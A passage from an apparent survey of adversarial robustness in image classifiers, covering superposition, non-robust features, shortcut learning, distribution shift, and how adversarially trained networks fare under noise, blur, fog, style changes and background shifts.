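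Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet versions of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. One version had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that those networks have less superposition, because a crowded layer is harder to rebuild when it has more features and more overlap between them. They could think of no other change that would make the activations easier to rebuild. However, a robust network may also discard detail, so that its activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlapped.

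Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features each image activated. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated an average of 126 features and PGD examples activated 351. An attack that works through interference should activate many features, but FGSM examples activated only 128. They give no figure for random noise of the same size, so it's hard to know how much of the PGD increase comes from interference and how much from showing the autoencoder unusual images.

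The larger gap, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge, is that they had no method for manipulating superposition in a real network. They could make ResNet18 more robust and measure the drop in the proxy for superposition, but they couldn't reduce superposition and test whether robustness rose. Their evidence therefore can't establish how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks.

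A different proxy gives a different answer about adversarial training. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measure each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculate an effective number of features,

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ).

F is 100 if 100 features have equal shares, and much lower if a few dominate. A layer counts as in superposition when F exceeds its number of neurons. In toy networks, where the researchers could calculate a reference value from the weights, F had a correlation of 0.94 with that value. F also depends on the size of the autoencoder, so it is mainly useful for comparing networks measured in the same way.

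Adversarial training did not always reduce F, as it should have if superposition caused adversarial vulnerability in a simple way. F rose to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features regardless of the task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many.

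This need not contradict the ResNet18 result of Gorton and Lewis. Their networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks push adversarial training towards fewer features. F also measures how many features are in use, not how badly they interfere, so a robust network might hold more features in a less harmful arrangement. But if robustness can go with either more or less superposition, the amount of superposition is a poor guide to how robust a network is, and any argument linking superposition to robustness has to depend on how the features are arranged.

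### Storage and data as explanations

Many of the facts fit both this account and the data-based one of Ilyas and colleagues. For example, adversarial perturbations usually look like noise. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to attacks disturbing many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. But the data-based account allows for this too, because it doesn't require predictive patterns to look meaningful to people. The linear explanation also predicts scattered small changes, so the appearance of the perturbations doesn't help much in choosing among the three.

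Attack transfer between networks is more useful evidence. Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks learn the same fragile patterns. If interference is the cause, networks must also arrange their features in the same way for attacks to transfer. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks on the synthetic task from different random starts. When the inputs for different classes were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs were active in matched pairs, the rate was 33%. When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to be active together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and the rate was 98%.

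The correct label followed the same rule in all three cases, so knowing that two networks have learned the same task is not enough to predict whether adversarial examples will transfer between them. The low transfer rate also suggests that Nakkiran's examples that fool only one network could come from feature overlaps specific to one training run. The high rate is harder to interpret because the data changed along with the arrangement of features. When neighbouring classes are active together, evidence for one class helps to predict the next.

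Unless someone measures how the features are arranged beforehand, as Stevinson and colleagues did, interference can account both for attacks that transfer between models and for attacks that don't, so it risks explaining too much. It also doesn't easily explain why perturbations made on a neural network lower the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees, which have no layers for features to share.

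The relabelling experiment, in which networks learned from adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target, is the hardest result for a pure interference account to explain. On that account, a network's readout for "cat" picks up small contributions from many unrelated features. This is much like Goh's mixture of a predictive pattern with a useless, fragile one. The fixed-target result counts against both explanations because new networks could not have learned to recognise real cats from contributions that have nothing to do with cats.

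Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful components, but they did not test this in their toy networks. It could be true if the features that interfere with "cat" are related to cats. Stevinson and colleagues found that classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had directions closer together in their vision transformers. But in that case the perturbation contains real information about the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues originally said.

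To some extent, the two accounts describe one process at two levels. The data supply fragile patterns, and the way a network packs them together determines how a change to one disturbs the rest. Elimadi's proposal combines the accounts in this way. They still differ on where fragility comes from. For Ilyas and colleagues, whether a pattern is robust depends on the data and the attacker's budget. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether the network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision or overlapping with them.

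Each explanation accounts for a case that the other can't. In the two-number example, the attacker reverses x₂, the more predictive but fragile number, in the input itself, so a network that relies on x₂ will fail however many dimensions it has. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, a network with enough dimensions has no adversarial examples, so the data doesn't force networks to be fragile.

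To find out which case photographs resemble, researchers would have to reduce the overlap between features throughout a network while keeping its training data, layer widths and clean accuracy the same. If robust accuracy then rose sharply, the main cause would be the way the network stores features, whereas little change would mean the main cause was fragile patterns in the data. Widening the last layer of the vision transformers was a partial test. It hardly changed robust accuracy, but it didn't keep the layer widths the same, and it left the earlier layers unchanged.

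A smaller version looks feasible now. One could build a synthetic classification task with and without a fragile predictive pattern, train networks that have either enough dimensions or too few, and run the relabelling procedure on all four combinations. The most important combination has no fragile pattern and too few dimensions. If new networks still learned the true labels from its adversarial examples, interference alone could produce the result that has so far been the best evidence for non-robust features.

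## Why the same features might fail under distribution shift

Many models will never be attacked, but they will be used on data that differ from their training data, such as photographs from a new camera or X-rays from a new hospital. They often do badly on such data, and the features that attackers exploit may cause these failures too.

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued for this connection in another of the 2019 *Distill* comments. Their argument has four steps:

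1. A model learns to rely on any statistic that predicts the label in its training data, including superficial ones that people don't notice.
2. Some of those statistics stop predicting the label when conditions change, and the model then loses accuracy.
3. An adversarial attack is the worst case of such a change.
4. One should therefore expect adversarial examples from any model that lacks robustness to distribution shift, and non-robust features are a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted.

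As evidence for the first step, they cite networks that correctly classified about half of the images in ImageNet from fine detail that looks uniformly grey to people. No attack had produced that detail, so this is more direct evidence of predictive patterns that people can't see than the relabelled training sets are.

Experiments on handwritten digits illustrate the first two steps. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on digits with little or no noise. Heatmaps of a few examples suggested that ordinary training favours local details, which predict clean digits best but are easily destroyed by noise. The ordinarily trained networks that did best in noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 averaged 77.8% accuracy at that level and 47.7% at 0.40.

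Ilyas and colleagues accepted most of the argument. They agreed that models should withstand much more than small changes measured by a norm, and said that finding more kinds of useful but incomprehensible patterns would support their own thesis. They added that researchers had mostly seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would not have, such as a decision boundary too close to the data. If the sensitivity comes from useful features, more accurate models may still have it.

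Because the two sides agreed so readily, neither examined the third step closely. "Worst case" has a definite meaning only once the allowed changes are specified. An attacker can make any change to the input below a small size limit, whereas fog or a move to a new hospital changes the inputs in one particular way, often by a large amount.

### Shortcuts and non-robust features

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings of interest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use position rather than shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing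 when the positions changed.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works only on the training pictures. A shortcut rule also works on new pictures from the same source, but fails when the source changes. The intended rule, which people decide on, works in every case. An ordinary test set can't separate a shortcut from the intended rule. In their example of classifying pictures of stars and moons, shape, position and the number of white pixels all distinguish the two classes equally well on such a test set.

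This also happens outside toy problems. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token in the image, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

Non-robust features also pass the ordinary test and fail under an attack. Whether they count as shortcuts depends on the settings of interest. If those settings include an attacker, every non-robust feature is a shortcut by definition. The connection that Gilmer and Hendrycks drew is then true, but it can't be used to predict how a model will perform in fog or at a new hospital. If the settings include only natural shifts like these, a non-robust feature is a shortcut only if it also fails under them, which only experiments can show. Geirhos and colleagues say that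 adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. They are right to say "partly", since Nakkiran's examples fooled a network without using any predictive pattern.

Many shortcuts are also robust features. Networks often recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. An attacker would have to make large changes to thousands of pixel values to turn grass into sand, which would exceed the usual limits on perturbation size. Adversarial training therefore doesn't penalise a network for relying on grass.

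### The shifts that an attack covers

Optimisation theory defines the third step exactly. Distributionally robust optimisation involves choosing a set of possible distributions, then looking for the decision with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in that set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field. Adversarial training is the same procedure applied to one particular set.

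To describe the set, imagine turning a distribution D into another distribution D′ by moving inputs around while keeping their labels. The Wasserstein-infinity distance between D and D′ is the length of the longest move, under whichever plan makes that longest move as short as possible. The ball of radius ε around D contains every distribution that one can reach by moving each input at most ε. Then

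When each input x can be changed by a perturbation δ of size at most ε, the model's expected worst-case loss on the distribution D equals its highest expected loss on any distribution D′ in the ball around D: E over D of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = max over D′ in the ball of E over D′ of [ L(θ, x, y) ].

The left side is the adversarial risk, the average loss when an attacker alters every input, and the right side is the ordinary average loss under the worst distribution in the ball. Moving every input to its worst point within ε produces a distribution in the ball, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Every distribution in the ball comes from moving inputs by at most ε, which can't raise the loss on any input above its worst value within that distance, so the right side is also no larger than the left. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018)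 proves the equality for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values, including a simple count of errors.

An attack is the worst case of a distribution shift if the shift stays within the perturbation ball. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255, and a faulty screen changes each colour value by up to eight brightness steps, differently for every picture. The model will still classify at least 75% of the pictures correctly on average. This assumes that its true robust accuracy is 75%, but measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value.

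Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, use the same guarantee in reverse. Suppose someone has tampered with the training pictures but not their labels, as in the attack that Nakkiran proposed. If no picture was changed by more than ε, each original picture lies within ε of its tampered version. The adversarial risk on the tampered data is then an upper bound on the ordinary risk on the original data, so adversarial training is a principled defence. The guarantee no longer holds if the tampering exceeds the ε used in training.

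The earlier two-number example shows what happens inside and outside the ball. The attacker's limit there was 0.2. One classifier used both numbers and relied mostly on the fragile x₂, while the robust one used only x₁. Their accuracies under three shifts are as follows:

| Shift | Longest move needed | Classifier using both | Classifier using only x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.7% | 84.1% |
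| x₂ no longer depends on the label | 0.1 | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| x₂ points to the wrong label | 0.2 | 9.0% | 84.1% |
| x₁ points to the wrong label | 2 | 91.0% | 15.9% |

The two shifts in x₂ lie within the ball, and the robust classifier withstands both. Reversing x₁ requires changes ten times the limit, and the robust classifier then does much worse than guessing because it relies only on x₁. If x₁ stands for grass and x₂ for a faint pattern in the animal's coat, reversing x₁ corresponds to showing the classifier a cow on a beach.

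Most shifts of practical interest lie far outside the ball. For ImageNet, the usual L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 move of at most about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. A pencil sketch of a dog, or a photograph taken with another camera a metre to the left, is farther than this budget allows from every image in the original data. Because the distance between distributions depends on the longest move, even a rare new kind of picture is enough to put a distribution outside the ball. The labels must also match, so if dogs are more common in a new place, the new distribution lies outside a ball of any radius, because some labels would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

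Limiting the average distance that pictures move to ε, rather than the distance each one moves, defines a larger ball of distributions. One picture in a hundred could then move by 100ε if the rest stayed unchanged. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves that the worst loss over such a ball is at least as high as the adversarial risk, so robustness to attacks is the weaker requirement. Redrawing every photograph as a sketch would still fall outside the ball, because every picture moves far. A model may do well on sketches anyway, but its robust accuracy doesn't guarantee it.

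### Errors in noise and the nearest adversarial example

Random noise is more closely connected to attacks, although it also lies far outside the ball. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out this connection for a flat decision boundary, such as a linear classifier's.

Take a correctly classified picture at distance d from such a boundary, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across. However many inputs there are, that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. The classifier makes an error when this number exceeds d, so the error rate is

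μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer, typically σ times the square root of the number of inputs, or 38.8 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 inputs. A classifier that withstands 99% of random changes of that length therefore fails under a chosen change about 167 times shorter. Spread evenly over the inputs, the chosen change alters each value by less than a sixth of a brightness step, while the noise typically alters it by about 25 steps. The ratio of the two lengths is only 24 for a CIFAR-10 picture because it has fewer inputs.

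The boundary moves away very slowly as the error rate in noise falls. For it to be 0.5 away, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, a classifier could misclassify only about three in ten million noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, and it still misclassified 22.5% of test pictures with that noise added. On this view, adversarial examples don't require strange pockets or folds in the boundary, because networks' nearest errors are about where one would expect given how often they fail in noise.

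The boundary of a deep network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the results were close to the formula's prediction. They differed most for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. PGD may also have missed closer errors. For one picture of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with "miniature poodle", and an attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. But when the attack could choose any class, it found an error at 0.024, with the class "indri". The formula describes only one part of the boundary, and the nearest error may lie across a different part.

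The conclusion about clean pictures depends on the error boundary being flat. A network could instead misclassify a picture exactly when it differs from the original by more than 38.96, in any direction. About 1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.1 would cross that limit, so the error rate in noise would be the same as with a flat boundary, but the nearest error would be 38.96 away instead of 0.23.

A weaker result holds for an error region of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the *noisy* copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the imaginary network, half of them lie within about 0.16, well under the limit of 0.23. So a network that makes errors in noise must also have adversarial examples close to noisy pictures. Whether it has them close to clean pictures depends on how flat the boundary is. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe boundaries that look nearly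 flat in some cross-sections and highly curved in others.

MNIST is an exception. Its digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network can ignore small changes by rounding every input value to 0 or 1, which produces a boundary that is far from flat. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD appears to do this. The training made it more robust to attacks but less robust to noise. Ford and colleagues found that it classified 78.2% of digits correctly in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

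The formula gives an easy check on new defences where the boundary is roughly flat, because a defence that moves the boundary further away must also reduce errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had failed because they only made gradients useless to an attacker, and none improved accuracy on noisy images.

### Whether adversarial examples are out of distribution

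Attacked data follow a different distribution from the original data, since they contain far more inputs that the model gets wrong. This doesn't settle whether a single adversarial example is a picture that the original source could have produced.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, assume that natural images form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. This surface is unknown for real photographs, so they built a dataset with a known one. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. They attacked these pictures with PGD and, for each attacked picture, looked for the closest one that the program could have drawn with the same letter and font. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the picture almost straight off the surface. They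 got similar results on handwritten characters, where they approximated the surface from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours.

But almost any small change would also leave the surface. For a given letter and font, the program has six adjustable quantities, while each picture has 784 pixel values, so on average less than 1% of the squared length of a random change lies along the surface. The experiment shows where ordinary adversarial examples lie, but leaving the surface can't fully explain why they work, because random noise leaves it too.

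The researchers also constructed adversarial examples that stay on the surface. They changed the inputs to an image generator instead of changing the pixels directly. The generator still produced a picture of the right class, but the classifier mislabeled it. One change removed the tail of a handwritten 8. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. As more training data lowered test error, attacks that stayed on the surface succeeded less often. This is expected, because the original source could have produced those pictures, so they are ordinary test errors. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in networks with adversarial training. The datasets were simple (letters, handwritten characters, clothing and small pictures of faces), so the two kinds of attack may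 be harder to separate in photographs, which contain noise from the camera's sensor.

This is consistent with the claim that adversarial perturbations carry real features. A dog's shape and a cat's faint pattern may never occur together in nature, even if each occurs separately. But it weakens the analogy with other distribution shifts. An X-ray from a new hospital is still a natural X-ray, whereas an ordinary attack produces an image that no hospital would. In this respect, attacks are more like added noise than a change of location.

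### Predictions for four kinds of shift

The clearest predictions from Gilmer and Hendrycks's argument therefore concern noise and other corruptions. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, a model that better resists L2 attacks should also make fewer errors in Gaussian noise. Blur removes fine detail, so it should harm a model less if training has discouraged reliance on faint patterns.

Fog and low contrast, however, weaken large-scale differences too. Suppose low contrast shrinks a difference of 60 brightness steps to 6. A network trained to ignore changes of up to 8 steps may then ignore that difference. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog and at low contrast, though they didn't test this explanation.

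Fragile patterns should still predict the label on a resampled test set such as CIFAR-10.1, which comes from nominally the same source as the original, so robust features offer little advantage there. The networks trained on the fixed-target set, which had to rely on fragile patterns, did about as well on CIFAR-10.1 as on the original test set. Those trained on the random-target set did about eight points worse, so some of what they had learned did not carry over.

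Moving from photographs to cartoons or sketches changes the style. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this a diversity shift, because the new pictures have properties that never occurred in training. Ordinary networks rely heavily on texture. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show that such networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". Robust features would help with sketches if a small change to an image can reverse the textures that networks rely on. That's plausible for very fine textures. But a sketch also removes broad areas of colour, which a small change can't reverse, so a robust model that relied on colour would fail too.

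The cow on the beach and the new hospital are examples of broken correlations. Xin and colleagues call these correlation shifts, where the same patterns appear but their relation to the label has changed. The argument gives no reason to expect training against small changes to help here. It could even do harm, as in the two-number example, if it makes the model rely more on a large, stable-looking pattern whose relation to the label later changes.

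Xin and colleagues also think small changes to single pictures are poorly suited to this problem. They instead trained with one perturbation shared across each group of pictures, such as animals on grass, to disrupt what the group had in common. In one test, where the training pictures had backgrounds typical of their class and the test pictures had random ones, the method raised accuracy only from 71.9% to 72.6%. They also cite evidence that methods that do well on diversity shifts tend to do badly on correlation shifts, and vice versa, so an average over both can hide a gain on one and a loss on the other.

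## How adversarially trained models perform under distribution shift

If fragile patterns also cause failures on new kinds of data, adversarially trained networks should do better on such data, especially under noise and blur. But these networks have lower clean accuracy, and less accurate networks usually do worse on shifted data. A fair test has to separate the effect of lower accuracy from any benefit of adversarial training.

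### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared each network's accuracy on shifted data with what its clean accuracy would predict. Suppose model A gets 80% of ordinary pictures and 75% of shifted ones right, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is ahead on both tests. But suppose also that ordinary models with A's clean accuracy usually get 70% of the shifted pictures right, and those with B's usually get 79%. A is then 5 points above expectation and B is 3 points below it. This difference is called effective robustness:

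effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β( acc₁(f) ).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that a model with the same acc₁ and no special robustness training would reach. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the two accuracies for 78 such ImageNet networks.

A training method can give a model high effective robustness and still make it less accurate on shifted data. If A came from adversarially training a network that got 78% of the shifted pictures right, the training lowered accuracy by 3 points on the data it was meant to help with. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on shifted data relative robustness, and they count a method as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

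"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or altered training images. The models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design are still informative.

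### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Any picture is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as edges and grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures with either the low or the high frequencies removed. In this experiment, which Gilmer and Hendrycks cited, networks still reached about 50% accuracy using only the highest frequencies, which are nearly invisible to people. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%.

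Both the high and low frequencies in an image help to predict its label, and training can change which of them a network relies on. Yin and colleagues added noise of a single frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency noise and slightly more sensitive to noise at the lowest frequencies. When the noise covered only a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

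This matches how adversarially trained networks perform on standard corruptions. Random noise contains much more high-frequency energy than natural images, and blur removes fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly change low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy under every kind of noise and many kinds of blur, but reduced it from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe low-contrast setting. Ford and colleagues made these measurements, and Yin and colleagues later explained them.

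Yin and colleagues trained a network without adversarial examples, but put a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies. Like adversarially trained networks, it did better in noise and blur and worse in fog and low contrast. So a bias towards low frequencies is enough to produce the trade-off. Adversarial training also changes the perturbations that attacks produce, which are mostly high-frequency for an ordinary network but shift towards low frequencies for an adversarially trained one.

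Frequency does not explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a model on noise with the same frequency profile as fog, which should have helped in fog if frequency were the full explanation, but accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the failure of such low-frequency training to the noise disrupting the normal statistics of natural images. Fog also reduces the contrast in the image itself, which added noise does not do, so a network that has learned to ignore the noise may be no better prepared for fog.

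On ImageNet, even the gain in noise can disappear. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. Its error on clean pictures was 46.2%, against 23.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They report errors under corruption relative to AlexNet, an older network whose score is set at 100, so lower scores are better:

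| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 91 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 86 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 72 |
| Fog | 66 | 118 |
| Low contrast | 71 | 111 |

Of the 15 corruptions tested, only glass blur and pixelation caused fewer errors after adversarial training. The result for artificial blur also held for real photographs. On 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr, adversarial training raised the error rate from 58.7% to 71.6%.

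Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network and by 22 points for this ImageNet network. A network that has lost 22 points must become much less sensitive to noise before it can match a normally trained network on noisy images. The score still rose much less in noise (by 11) than in fog (by 52).

### Video frames and new test sets

Among the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues studied, the changes between neighbouring video frames are most like an adversarial attack. For each video, they tested the network on one frame and then on up to 20 nearby frames that people judged similar, and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of them. As in an attack, the changes are small and the worst one determines the result, but nobody optimises the frames against the network.

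Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were still less accurate on the worst frame than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 points on the second. Adversarial training made predictions steadier from frame to frame, but not enough to offset the networks' lower starting accuracy.

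ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and nearly all networks do worse on it than on the original. Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training gave almost no benefit on this test set, as expected for a resampled one. Among models other than the standard ones, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and robustness to attacks was −0.05. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of −0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for one adversarially trained at 4/255 and 1.4 for one trained at 8/255. The network trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of only 47.9%, too low to justify using it for about two extra points of effective robustness.

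### Changes of style and place

Outside video, adversarial training has its best result on the shift from photographs to drawings, although the evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Taori and colleagues tested a network that combined PGD training with layers designed to remove noise from its internal activations. It passed both of their tests on ImageNet-R, with effective robustness of 22.7 points and accuracy 5.7 points higher than the network it was based on.

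The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and colleagues did worse than the ordinary network on ImageNet-R, with an error of 68.6% against 63.9%. The gap was much larger on ordinary photographs of the same classes, where its error was 25.1% against 7.9%. Much of what the network lost therefore seems to be information that helps with photographs but not with drawings, such as natural texture. The network that Taori and colleagues tested kept more of its clean accuracy, which probably helps explain its better result. Its denoising layers may also have helped.

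Data augmentation is a better way to get this benefit than adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2% by combining two methods that distort training pictures in varied ways without targeting the network's weaknesses. The error on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8%. If texture is the problem, augmentation can evidently reduce a network's reliance on it without discarding as much useful information as adversarial training does.

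A change of country can raise a network's error much more than a change of camera or year. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Pictures from an older camera raised the error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, and pictures from earlier years made even less difference. On shopfronts in France, the error was 56.7%, and four ways of altering the training pictures left it between 55.4% and 59.3%. They did not try adversarial training on this task, but resistance to faint patterns seems unlikely to help much, since French shopfronts differ in their architecture.

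Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested adversarially trained networks on a change of location. They used TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife pictures from automatic cameras, and tested on camera locations that were absent from the training data. For the adversarially trained networks, half the training loss came from clean pictures and half from pictures attacked at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. At the new locations, an ordinary network classified 44.1% of the pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 27.5%. At the training locations, the figures were 86.7% and 71.6%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about the same number of points in both places, but the loss was a much larger share of the ordinary network's accuracy at the new locations.

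### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Suppose a network can identify a cow by its shape or by the grass around it. Researchers call the shape a core feature, because it makes the label correct, and the grass a spurious feature. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that an attacker can make it useful for the network to rely on the grass as well, even when the shape alone would be enough without the attacker.

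They prove a formula for a linear model that predicts a number y from Gaussian inputs. Let θ be the model's list of weights and σ its root-mean-square error on clean inputs. The expected squared error under attack is then

c₂σ² + ( c₁σ + ε‖θ‖* )²,

where c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36. The term ‖θ‖* measures how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction. For an L2 attacker it is the L2 length of the weight list, for an L-infinity attacker it is the sum of the absolute weights, and for an L1 attacker, whose changes may add up to at most the budget, it is the largest single weight.

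A small example shows what follows. Let y equal the core input, and let the spurious input be an exact copy of it in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core input, or a weight of 0.5 on each. Both models predict y perfectly on clean data, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either. Under attack they differ:

| Attacker's norm | Prediction shift, core input only | Prediction shift, weight split equally |
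|---|---|---|
| L1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| L2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| L-infinity | ε | ε |

Adversarial training against L1 or L2 attacks favours splitting weight between the core and spurious inputs, because the attacker has to divide a limited budget between them. An L-infinity attacker can change both inputs by the full ε, so splitting the weight doesn't help. But if the spurious input is three times as large as the core one, a weight of one third on it gives the same predictions as a weight of one on the core input, and the L-infinity attacker can move those predictions by only ε/3. Training then favours dropping the core input altogether. Grass is this kind of cue, because a small attack can't turn it into sand.

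If the two inputs then become unrelated, the model that uses only the core input still predicts perfectly, while the split model's squared error rises from zero to half the variance of y. In their own simulations, Moayeri and colleagues used spurious inputs that were only partly correlated with the core ones. Reliance on the spurious inputs still grew with the budget for L1 and L2 attacks. For L-infinity attacks, it grew when they enlarged the spurious inputs.

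The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, as an animal and its background roughly do. An object's colour and shape can't be separated this way. The theory also describes the best possible solution with unlimited data, and a deep network trained on a finite dataset may learn a different one.

### Measurements of background reliance

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each of the L2 and L-infinity norms, with ordinary ResNets. ImageNet-9 gives a fairly direct test of reliance on backgrounds. Its images show objects pasted onto backgrounds from either other pictures of the same class or pictures of random classes. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much a network loses when the background stops predicting the label. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks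 lost more than the ordinary network of the same design. A ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary one lost 9.7%.

The Waterbirds dataset shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds appear on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a final layer on these pictures. All ten networks adversarially trained with L2 perturbations, and six of the ten trained with L-infinity perturbations, then had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than ordinarily trained networks. The researchers also added noise to either the object or its background. As the perturbations allowed in L2 training grew larger, noise on the object did relatively less harm and noise on the background relatively more. For L-infinity training,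 the same shift appeared on one of two datasets.

The theory predicts the stronger effect for L2. The even split on ImageNet-9 suggests that L-infinity training does not reliably increase reliance on backgrounds. In some larger networks, it seemed to reduce that reliance, which the theory does not explain.

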